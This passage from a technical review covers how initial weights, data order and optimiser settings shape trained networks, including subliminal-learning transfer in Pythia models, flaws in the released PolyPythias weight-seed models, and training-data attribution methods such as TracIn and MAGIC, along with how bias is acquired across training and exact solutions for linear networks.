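Neither study can separate the initial weights from the data order. For image classifiers, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied one feature of the initial weights directly, namely their scale. The initial weights are random numbers from a bell curve, and Das and colleagues multiplied its width by a factor $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 2.5. They defined initialisation memory as

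$$M = \max_\sigma \bar a(\sigma) - \min_\sigma \bar a(\sigma)$$

where $\bar a(\sigma)$ is the mean test accuracy of networks that started at scale $\sigma$, usually over ten seeds. If $M$ is zero, the starting scale has no effect on the finished networks' mean accuracy.

They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on batches of 128 images with a low learning rate of 0.001. With plain SGD, mean test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. With Adam, the spread was 4.3 points. The SGD networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training images at every scale, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference in test accuracy.

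When Das and colleagues extended the SGD runs from 300 epochs (passes through the data) to 5,000, the spread was still about 26 points, though they used only one seed for this test. With a standard, well-tuned recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a penalty on large weights and randomly altered images), mean accuracy was 94.2% at both the smallest and the largest scale, so the spread between them was zero. They did not test the scales in between with this recipe.

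Fitting the data does not erase the start because, as in the random-label experiments of Liu and colleagues, the gradient almost vanishes once the network fits its examples. A toy network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and output $uv$ shows what can still move the weights. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The gradients for $u$ and $v$ are then $gv$ and $gu$, and one step of SGD gives

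$$(u - \eta g v)^2 - (v - \eta g u)^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(u^2 - v^2)$$

The imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ comes from the initial weights, and each step removes only a fraction $\eta^2 g^2$ of it. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $g = 1$, this fraction is one millionth. When the data are nearly fitted, $g$ is small and is mostly noise from the random batches. The average square of this noise is proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size.

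Other parts of a recipe act faster. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, removes about $2\eta\lambda$ of the imbalance. Adam divides the two gradients by different numbers, so the terms proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel, and the imbalance can change by an amount proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. Adding these effects up over training gives the three "clocks" that Das and colleagues propose:

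$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_t \eta_t^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda \sum_t \eta_t, \qquad T_{\text{Adam}} = \sum_t \eta_t$$

On this account, a network stops depending on its starting scale once one of these clocks has run far enough, regardless of the number of epochs. The table gives the first clock's values for plain SGD runs that fitted nearly all their training images. These values don't account for the gradually decreasing learning rate in the 300-epoch runs, and some of the spreads come from a single seed.

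| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The spread falls as the clock advances, with one small exception. The 5,000-epoch run fits this pattern because its clock had hardly moved. Increasing weight decay gives a similar result. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.005 moved the second clock from 0.94 to 4.7 and cut the spread from 17.4 points to 0.9. But the formulas are exact only for simple linear networks, and they don't predict how far a clock must run.

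A well-tuned language model may still keep traces of its seed. Das and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their experiments varied the scale of the weights in image classifiers, and their measure averages over seeds, which removes the differences between seeds that PolyPythias reveals.

### Separating initial weights from data order

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order in language models, researchers need pairs of training runs that share one but not the other, and a measurement that is sensitive to how similar two models are. For the measurement, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues had discovered this effect by giving a teacher model a preference for some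 animal and having it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A student that learns to match these outputs under a squared-error loss takes a first step of $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

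$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the student has different weights, it also has a different $J$, and this guarantee fails. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initial weights, which suggested that shared initial weights might be necessary.

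Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models that have 160 million weights. They fine-tuned teachers to complete prompts like "My favorite animal is the" with dog, cat, lion or pig. They then had the teachers continue lists of random numbers, discarded any output that wasn't a clean list of numbers, and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. They trained control students on numbers generated by the same model without the animal preference. They counted a run as a success if its student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair of models did.

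| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in the animal's probability among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of runs above every control, so transfer occurs in all four conditions and does not require the teacher and student to share initial weights or data order. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The last column makes transfer look stronger than it usually is because it excludes failed runs, which make up more than four in five runs in the bottom two rows.

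Shared initial weights still help in Pythia. For the dog preference, the average gain was about 7 points higher when the models shared their initial weights than when they shared neither initial weights nor data order. Sharing only the data order gave no higher average gain than sharing neither, and the median gain for dog was lower (3.3, compared with 5.6). The pooled median is higher with a shared data order (1.9) than with neither (0.8), but the two rows contain different mixtures of animals. Dog runs, which have larger gains, make up about half of the successes in the data-order row and a fifth in the bottom row.

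The strong transfer in the top row seems to depend on the models having the same finished weights. Another run by Tang and colleagues counts against explaining the big drop from 35.3 to 6.0 as an interaction between initial weights and data order. They retrained Pythia with its original initial weights, data order and version of the training software, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders. Repeating the run from the same seed apparently did not reproduce the finished weights closely enough to give the stronger transfer.

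Sharing initial weights does not always help either. When Tang and colleagues changed the whole text collection instead of its order in OLMo models with a billion weights, they found no detectable benefit from sharing initial weights. A student with the same base model as its teacher also had no consistent advantage in a second kind of training, where the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This kind of training can expose the student to the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, even though the text never mentions the animal. The Pythia results are also limited because the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at ordinary text.

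### An error in the released models

Tang and colleagues had to train some of these models themselves because the public ones were not as described. PolyPythias includes three "weight-seed" models that should have Pythia's data order but different initial weights. Their random weights at step 0 do differ from Pythia's, but their weights at step 1 are identical to Pythia's, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that the finished models were trained from the step 1 weights.

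The three models therefore share both their initial weights and their data order with Pythia, so they should be close copies of it. But transfer between them and Pythia was much weaker than within a single model. The first saved change in their weights, from step 1 to step 2, also had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with Pythia's, when it should have been close to 1.

The likely cause is the optimiser's state. The learning rate is zero at the first step, so that step leaves the weights unchanged, but Adam still adds the gradient to its running averages. The software appears to have computed this gradient with the new random weights, then replaced them with Pythia's and kept the averages. Tang and colleagues checked this on a set of weights whose gradient they could calculate exactly. Their predicted update matched the real one with a similarity of 0.997 in all three models. By the end of training,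 the three models were about as far from Pythia in parameter space as models trained with a different data order. A small initial difference had grown, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, though rounding may have contributed.

Anyone who used the released weight-seed models to show that a result holds for different initial weights has weaker evidence than they thought. This may affect Dahiya and Blondin's results, since some of their nine extra runs of the name-completion task were supposed to differ only in their initial weights. The ordinary PolyPythias seeds don't seem to have this problem, since the three that Tang and colleagues checked have different initial weights.

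Tang and colleagues also found that the models meant to vary only the data order do not have the same orders as the ordinary seeds with matching numbers, contrary to the claim in the release. They could tell because a token's row in the model's input matrix stays practically unchanged until the token appears in training, so the set of unchanged rows in an early checkpoint is a fingerprint of the data order.

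Tang and colleagues trained a second copy of Pythia with a newer version of the training software, and it developed differently from the other models. In most runs, a model's ability to pass a preference on to a copy of itself stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a time that varied from run to run. In this copy, it improved much less. The newer software lowers the learning rate more gradually, so the sum of the learning rates over the run was about 6% higher. They noticed this only because weight decay had shrunk the rows for unused tokens more than in the older runs.

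## The effect of training data and its timing

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, models that shared only their data order were no better at passing on a preference than models that shared nothing. That result concerns a random shuffle of a whole dataset, so a single document could still matter a great deal, as could deliberately putting all the code before all the English.

### Two questions about one example

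A developer may suspect that one training document caused a model's strange answer. The document's average effect on retrained models may differ from its effect in the run that produced that model. Biderman and colleagues cite three recent papers that confuse these two effects.

In a hypothetical case, a document raises the probability of the strange answer by 30 percentage points if it appears in the last tenth of training, and otherwise has no effect. Its average effect over random orderings of the training data is 3 points, but its effect in any single run is either 30 points or zero.

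Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state the problem as an equation. Let $f$ be a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question, and let $\hat f$ be a prediction of $f$ from the training data. Averaged over the random choices in training, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between seeds, which no function of the data can predict. It may be large for single answers, as it was in the PolyPythias models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix every random choice, which makes the second term zero, and study the effect of the data on that one run. A researcher can average the effects from many single runs, but can't recover the effect in one run from the average.

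### Estimating influence from checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method that needs only saved checkpoints and the ability to compute gradients. It starts from an ideal version, which adds up how much the loss on a test example $z'$ falls each time training uses an example $z$. If each step uses one example, the totals for all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the loss on $z'$ over the whole run.

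Nobody can compute this after the fact without replaying the run, so TracIn makes two approximations. The first is that a small step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. The second is to compute this product only at the $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}; z')$$

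Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta_{t_i}$ is the weights at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that stage. An invented model with two weights and two checkpoints shows the arithmetic:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient for $z$ | Gradient for $z'$ | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.05 | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.05 |

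The score is 0.45, so the training example helped overall, although by the late checkpoint it had begun to hurt slightly. A researcher who used only the late checkpoint would have concluded that the example was harmful. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save computing. In a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. By the end of training, the loss has levelled off and its gradients are tiny. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly also worked better than the same number spaced evenly.

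TracIn can find mislabelled training data. Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in a training set, then ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Over 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two older methods. Early checkpoints were better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, while later ones were better for trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

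The approximation for a single step is usually good. In the digit classifier, predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.978. Using checkpoints is more problematic because the derivation assumes that training visits every example once between consecutive checkpoints, whereas a language model may see a document only once in the whole run. Most terms in the sum then estimate the effect the document would have had if training had used it at that point. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that two identical examples get identical scores even if training used them at different times, which makes the checkpoint version closer to an average over runs than to a measure of what happened in this run. Outliers with very large gradients also get inflated scores.

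A deeper problem is that TracIn counts only the change in loss during an example's own step and ignores how that step affects later ones. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, starting at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ on two identical training examples, A and B, and on the test example. The learning rate is 0.5. The step on A moves the weight to 0.5 and cuts the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on B then moves the weight to 0.75 and cuts the test loss to 0.031. Even the ideal version of TracIn gives A four times as much credit as B (0.375 against 0.094). But removing either example has the same effect, because the weight ends at 0.5 in both cases. It is reasonable to divide up the fall in loss in the order it happened, as TracIn does, but this doesn't predict the effect of removing an example.

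### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does follow each example to the end. It multiplies the loss on training example $i$ by a number $w_i$, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. The measurement $f$ then depends on all these numbers, and its derivative with respect to them is the metagradient. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples $S$, MAGIC adds up their entries and changes the sign:

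$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{with } S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The computation runs backwards through training, starting with how $f$ depends on the final weights. At each step, it calculates how much that step's examples affected $f$, then how $f$ depends on the state before the step. This requires every intermediate state in reverse order, including Adam's averages. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, explains that the algorithm recreates these states from saved checkpoints.

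In the one-weight model, the metagradient correctly gives A and B equal credit, but it predicts that removing either would raise the loss by 0.063, when the true figure is 0.094. The method assumes that $f$ changes linearly with the $w_i$, and removing half the training data is too large a change for that assumption to hold.

The predictions are very accurate when little data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom trained an image classifier on many versions of a dataset, each missing a random 1% of the examples, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The correlation was 0.96, versus 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

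These tests are narrower than the correlations suggest. Both language models were already pretrained, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning data. The removals were random, whereas a developer would usually want to remove every document on some subject, which is where backup causes interfere. MAGIC also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and with many standard recipes it doesn't. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data in those steps.

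Computing time is another obstacle. Each measurement needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model, so explaining 1,000 answers would take as long as several thousand training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this time by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of many answers. If the answers depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations capture most of what separate passes would have found. Their methods beat the available alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model has.

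### Influence that changes during training

A single score for a training example over the whole run can hide the fact that the example helped at one stage and hurt at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies such reversals in a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" because both are animals. Once the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow".

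To measure influence at a checkpoint, Lee and colleagues sample many weight settings near it and calculate how the losses on two examples vary together:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If settings that are good for "dog" also tend to be good for "sparrow", the covariance is positive, the influence is negative, and more training on "dog" should lower the loss on "sparrow". The formula also predicts spikes in influence when the network is passing from one solution to another, because the sampled settings then include both. If a fraction $\pi$ of them belong to the new solution, the switch adds a term to the covariance proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest when the two solutions are equally common. The term is also largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions, so a spike may identify the data that the transition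 affects most.

Lee and colleagues checked these predictions by retraining. When they left out "dog" altogether, the losses on other examples changed over time much as the formula had predicted. When they removed examples for only short periods, the damage was greatest if the period included the predicted peak. This is strong evidence that timing matters in the toy network. In language models, the evidence is only that influence between certain tokens, such as delimiters and repeated patterns, changes suddenly at about the same time as known transitions.

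### Distance to the final weights

All these methods need a target, such as the loss on one question, and it is hard to choose one that represents everything a language model learns. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid the choice by using the finished model's weights $\theta^*$ as the target. A batch contributes as much as its update $\Delta_t$ reduces the squared distance to those weights:

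$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is large when the update points towards the final weights, and the second penalises large updates. Nishida and colleagues score single examples by splitting the update into one part per example and evaluating the gradients at the nearest earlier checkpoint.

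They applied this to 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs of 70 million to 12 billion weights. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, contributions peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, almost no examples moved the weights away from their final values, but near the end 8 to 10% did. Text that a large model found hard to predict contributed more than its share in the middle of training and about its share before and after.

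The subject of the text also mattered. For each interval between checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues took 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas and looked at the top and bottom 5%. Early in training, science and computing were heavily represented at the bottom, while literature was relatively prominent at the top. Later, science and computing became more common at the top, and literature became more common at the bottom. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and seeds, except in one of the two PolyPythias runs that went wrong.

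Three of the 18 runs are the faulty weight-seed models, which started from Pythia's own initial weights, so their close agreement is little evidence about whether initial weights matter. The checkpoint approximation is also least accurate early in training. When Nishida and colleagues reran parts of the smallest model's training and saved every step, approximate and exact scores correlated at 0.62 near step 1,000 and 0.95 near step 100,000. The part of the finding about literature depends on the less reliable early scores.

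Even an exact score would only measure how much an example moved the weights toward their final values, which few people care about for its own sake. Very different weights can compute the same function, as in Kim's toy model, so a model could already behave just like the finished one while its weights are still far from the final ones. Training also doesn't have to take a straight path. If the weights are at (0, 0) and will end at (10, 0), a step to (0, 1) raises the squared distance from 100 to 101 and counts as harmful, even if the network had to go that way. An example that taught the network something useful but temporary could get a negative score for the same reason. The ranking of examples also depends on the chosen endpoint. Replacing the final weights with those from step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking, but using much earlier endpoints changed it a lot.

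Nishida and colleagues compared their scores with TracIn-style scores for the loss on four kinds of text. The results depended heavily on the kind of text and did not consistently show the shift from literature to science, so the shift may mostly reflect how the weights move. Nishida and colleagues also describe work by Wang and colleagues that gives some support for a shift in behaviour. When the target was mathematical text, general web text mattered more early in training than it did later.

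Developers of recent language models often save much of their maths and code data for late in training, and Nishida and colleagues see their results as support for this. But the models they studied were trained on data in random order. Testing whether it helps to move science data to the end would require a separate training run with the data in that order.

### Training on one kind of data first

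Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, did train models on data in a deliberate order. They define primacy bias as lasting harm that early data do to a model's ability to learn later data. To measure it, they train one model on the target data from the start and another on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, made up mostly of target data. For a model with $N$ weights, the bias is the gap in target loss that remains after long training:

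$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target first}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

Harwani and Zheng first trained small image classifiers on real images with random labels, much as Liu and colleagues did, and then on the real task. Narrow networks never fully recovered from the first phase, although they could learn the task well if they started with it. The gap between networks trained in these two ways shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and almost vanished. Harwani and Zheng also compared the neurons most active on the random labels after the first phase with those most active on the real task at the end. The overlap was generally greatest in the narrow networks. They infer that a wide network can learn the new task with neurons it has hardly used, while a narrow one has to repurpose neurons it already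 uses for the random labels. This is plausible, but width could affect both the overlap and the gap without one causing the other.

Researchers trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, each model saw only English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, every model saw mostly English. At all three sizes, the models that hadn't started with English finished with substantially higher loss on English than those that had.

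The gap persisted even in the largest of these models, which may seem to contradict the paper's title. But Harwani and Zheng gave larger models more data, so even the largest remained small for what it had to learn. They argue that a model's size relative to its data protects it. The language experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, because Harwani and Zheng never enlarged a model in them while keeping the data fixed.

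The models that started with English also saw about twice as much English in total, so their advantage could come from the amount as well as the order. Harwani and Zheng observed that each half was long enough for the loss to largely converge, which makes the amount less likely to explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison would give every model the same documents and change only when they appear. Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, draws 30% of all batches from a sample of the later English data. It lowered the English loss of the billion-weight models in every case they tested, but the same doubt applies because it also gave those models more training on English. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the early data, so the gain on English outweighed any harm to performance on the early data.

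Primacy bias is compatible with the observation that late examples have the most influence on a finished model, because a late document can change particular answers while early data affect how well the model learns everything that follows. How much early data matter depends on the training recipe. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a better recipe removed the harm from memorising random labels without changing the network's size.

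### When models acquire social bias

Social bias is one of the few properties that researchers have followed through every stage of training and across seeds and data recipes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints. One of its two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length, so 50% should mean no preference.

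In the OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, the score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. Most of that rise seems to have come even earlier. In a separate run from the same initial weights, with more closely spaced checkpoints, the score went from 46.1% in the untrained network to 55.9% at step 10,000 and 57.7% at step 20,000, about 1% of the way through pretraining. After all the later stages, the finished assistant scored 59.7%.

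The untrained network's scores show that 50% is not a reliable zero point. It scored 21% on pairs about religion, presumably because of the length and spelling of the sentences, since it had learned nothing about religion. The finished assistant scored 44% on the same pairs. Its preference for the stereotype had more than doubled, even though a score below 50%, taken literally, means that it prefers sentences that go against the stereotype. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level.

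Yahia and colleagues suggest that models pick up stereotypes so early because stereotypes are partly patterns in which words occur together, and these are among the first things a language model learns. They measured how strongly a word $u$ for a group and a describing word $v$ are associated in the training text:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

This measure is zero if the words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so twice as often. The researchers then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more in pairs where the text favoured it more, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found this relationship from step 2,000 onwards, but not in the untrained networks. This fits their explanation but is only a correlation. The pronoun-swapping experiments in *Rewriting History* give causal evidence that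 such patterns in the text contribute to the models' preferences, at least for gender and professions.

Post-training changed little in the three families of small models that Yahia and colleagues studied. They scrambled the words for the group in each sentence, then restored the network's activations one place at a time to see where this brought the preference back. The important places were nearly the same before and after post-training. Activations copied from the base model into the assistant, or the other way round, worked about as well as a model's own. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining, but they did not test such an intervention. Bias acquired early can also be reduced later. The Pythia team reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns late in pretraining, long after these models acquire most of it. The tests also measure the probability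 of sentences, and an assistant might assign a stereotype high probability without ever expressing it to a user.

To estimate the effect of chance, Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ran from 45.8% to 65.3%. They take this as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences. The size of the test explains most of this range, since only 72 pairs concern physical appearance and the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 pairs. If a model's choice on each pair were an independent coin toss, weighted to match the average score, the standard deviation would be 5.8 points for 72 pairs and 1.2 points for all 1,677. The observed values were 5.9 and 1.2, so the results give no reason to think that this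 kind of bias is especially sensitive to the seed.

The same caution applies to their comparison of 25 data recipes, which uses billion-weight DataDecide models and only one seed per recipe. The effects look irregular. Removing text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. If seeds vary as much here as in the smaller Pythia models, the difference between two runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a change of 1.85 could easily be noise and 3.70 is borderline.

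One effect is too large to be explained by variation between runs. Training on the DCLM-Baseline collection gave a bias score of 59.2%, while training on only the 3% of it kept by an additional filter for educational text gave 52.0%. Milder versions of the filter lowered the score less. So the choice of data can change this bias, even if most individual choices have effects too small to establish from one run each. The comparison doesn't show whether any particular kind of document caused the change, because such a strict filter changes almost everything about the text at once.

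### Swapping instruction data between two models

Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether language models get them from pretraining or from instruction tuning, the post-training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used, Tulu-2 and Flan. In a method they call cross-tuning, they trained each model on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination.

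The study tested 32 biases. One was anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by an irrelevant number. To test it, one version of a question asks what share of a budget to allocate, while the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model's score for the bias is the difference between its average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and each model is described by its 32 scores. Models that share an instruction dataset should have similar scores if instruction data cause the biases, while similar scores would be expected among models that share a base model if pretraining causes them.

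The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Models with different base models were on average 12% further apart than models with the same one, while the difference for instruction data was only 4%. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups by their scores alone almost reproduced the division by base model. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned on two datasets. A 12% difference is modest, so much of the variation between models has some other source. Part of it is chance, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

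The scores before and after the original instruction tuning complicate the conclusion that pretraining is the main cause:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

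Neither pretrained model had much of these biases. They appeared with instruction tuning, and the direction of the first two depended on the base model. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most of the cross-tuned models kept their base model's direction. The two stages seem to interact, with pretraining setting a tendency and instruction tuning bringing it out. Itzhak and colleagues similarly describe a latent bias that becomes observable. If so, it is misleading to attribute the biases mostly to pretraining, since there would have been little bias without instruction tuning.

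The design also can't show which aspect of pretraining mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in training text, architecture, size and training objective, and swapping instruction datasets leaves all those differences in place. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain one architecture on two different collections and then give both models the same instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. The DataDecide models, which share an architecture but differ in their training text, would now allow a small version of this test without new pretraining.

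## How optimisers and architectures select among solutions

Nobody can yet calculate how differences in architecture or training objective, like those between OLMo and T5, affect what a large model learns. For some very small networks, researchers can use a formula to calculate which solution training reaches, given the data, the initial weights and the optimiser. These networks are too simple to be useful, but they provide the clearest examples of a theory of inductive bias.

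### Learning strong patterns first

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but the second layer changes how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of its training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

They split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. (The patterns are the singular vectors of the input-output correlation matrix, and the strengths are its singular values.) In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weak one dogs from cats. Each pattern passes through one weight in each layer, and the network's version of it has strength $a$, the product of those two weights. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny,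 then

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. Growth stops at the correct strength, $a = s$. It is also very slow at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. From a starting strength $a_0$, the network reaches half the correct strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

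| Starting strength $a_0$ | Strong pattern ($s=3$) | Weak pattern ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33 τ | 3.45 τ |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 τ | 6.91 τ |

The data therefore set the order of learning, and the initial scale sets the delay. The result also depends on when training stops. With $a_0 = 0.001$, a model stopped at $2\tau$ has learned 98% of the strong pattern but only 5% of the weak one, although it would have learned both with longer training.

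The order in which a network learns patterns also depends on its architecture. A one-layer network follows $\tau\, da/dt = s - a$, so starting from zero it reaches half strength on every pattern at the same time, $0.69\tau$. The number of hidden neurons also limits what a two-layer network can learn. With only one hidden neuron, the network learns the strongest pattern and none of the others.

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple functions, here meaning those made of few patterns, before complex ones. It would explain the order in which the toy network of Lee and colleagues learned its distinctions.

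The formula depends on two strong assumptions: that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the initial weights already line up with the patterns. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* points out that the assumption about the weights fails in most real settings. But weights that start small line up before the network has learned much, so the formula is still a good approximation. Saxe and colleagues also compared the formula with a network that had a nonlinear step between its layers and found similar curves, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

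Ordinary networks don't split into exact patterns, but researchers can extract something similar from their checkpoints. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, takes the weight changes between successive checkpoints and finds the directions, or modes, that best summarise them. In small networks fitted to a sine curve, ten modes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in what the network had learned to output. Small transformers needed the equivalent of about 4 modes to copy a visible token, 11 to do induction and 13 to memorise random labels. Suppressing the leading modes during training on an induction task lowered accuracy on unseen sequences, while suppressing matched control directions did not. Honarvar also applied the method to the 70-million-weight Pythia model. The modes are computed from the complete record of a run, so they describe training only after it has finished, whereas Saxe's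 formula predicts it.

### How the starting scale chooses an answer

In Saxe's network, all starting points lead to the same function if training lasts long enough. A second solvable network ends in different places. Suppose a model has two inputs and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input (2, 1) and correct output 2. Any weights with

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 2$$

fit perfectly, and the data can't say which to prefer.

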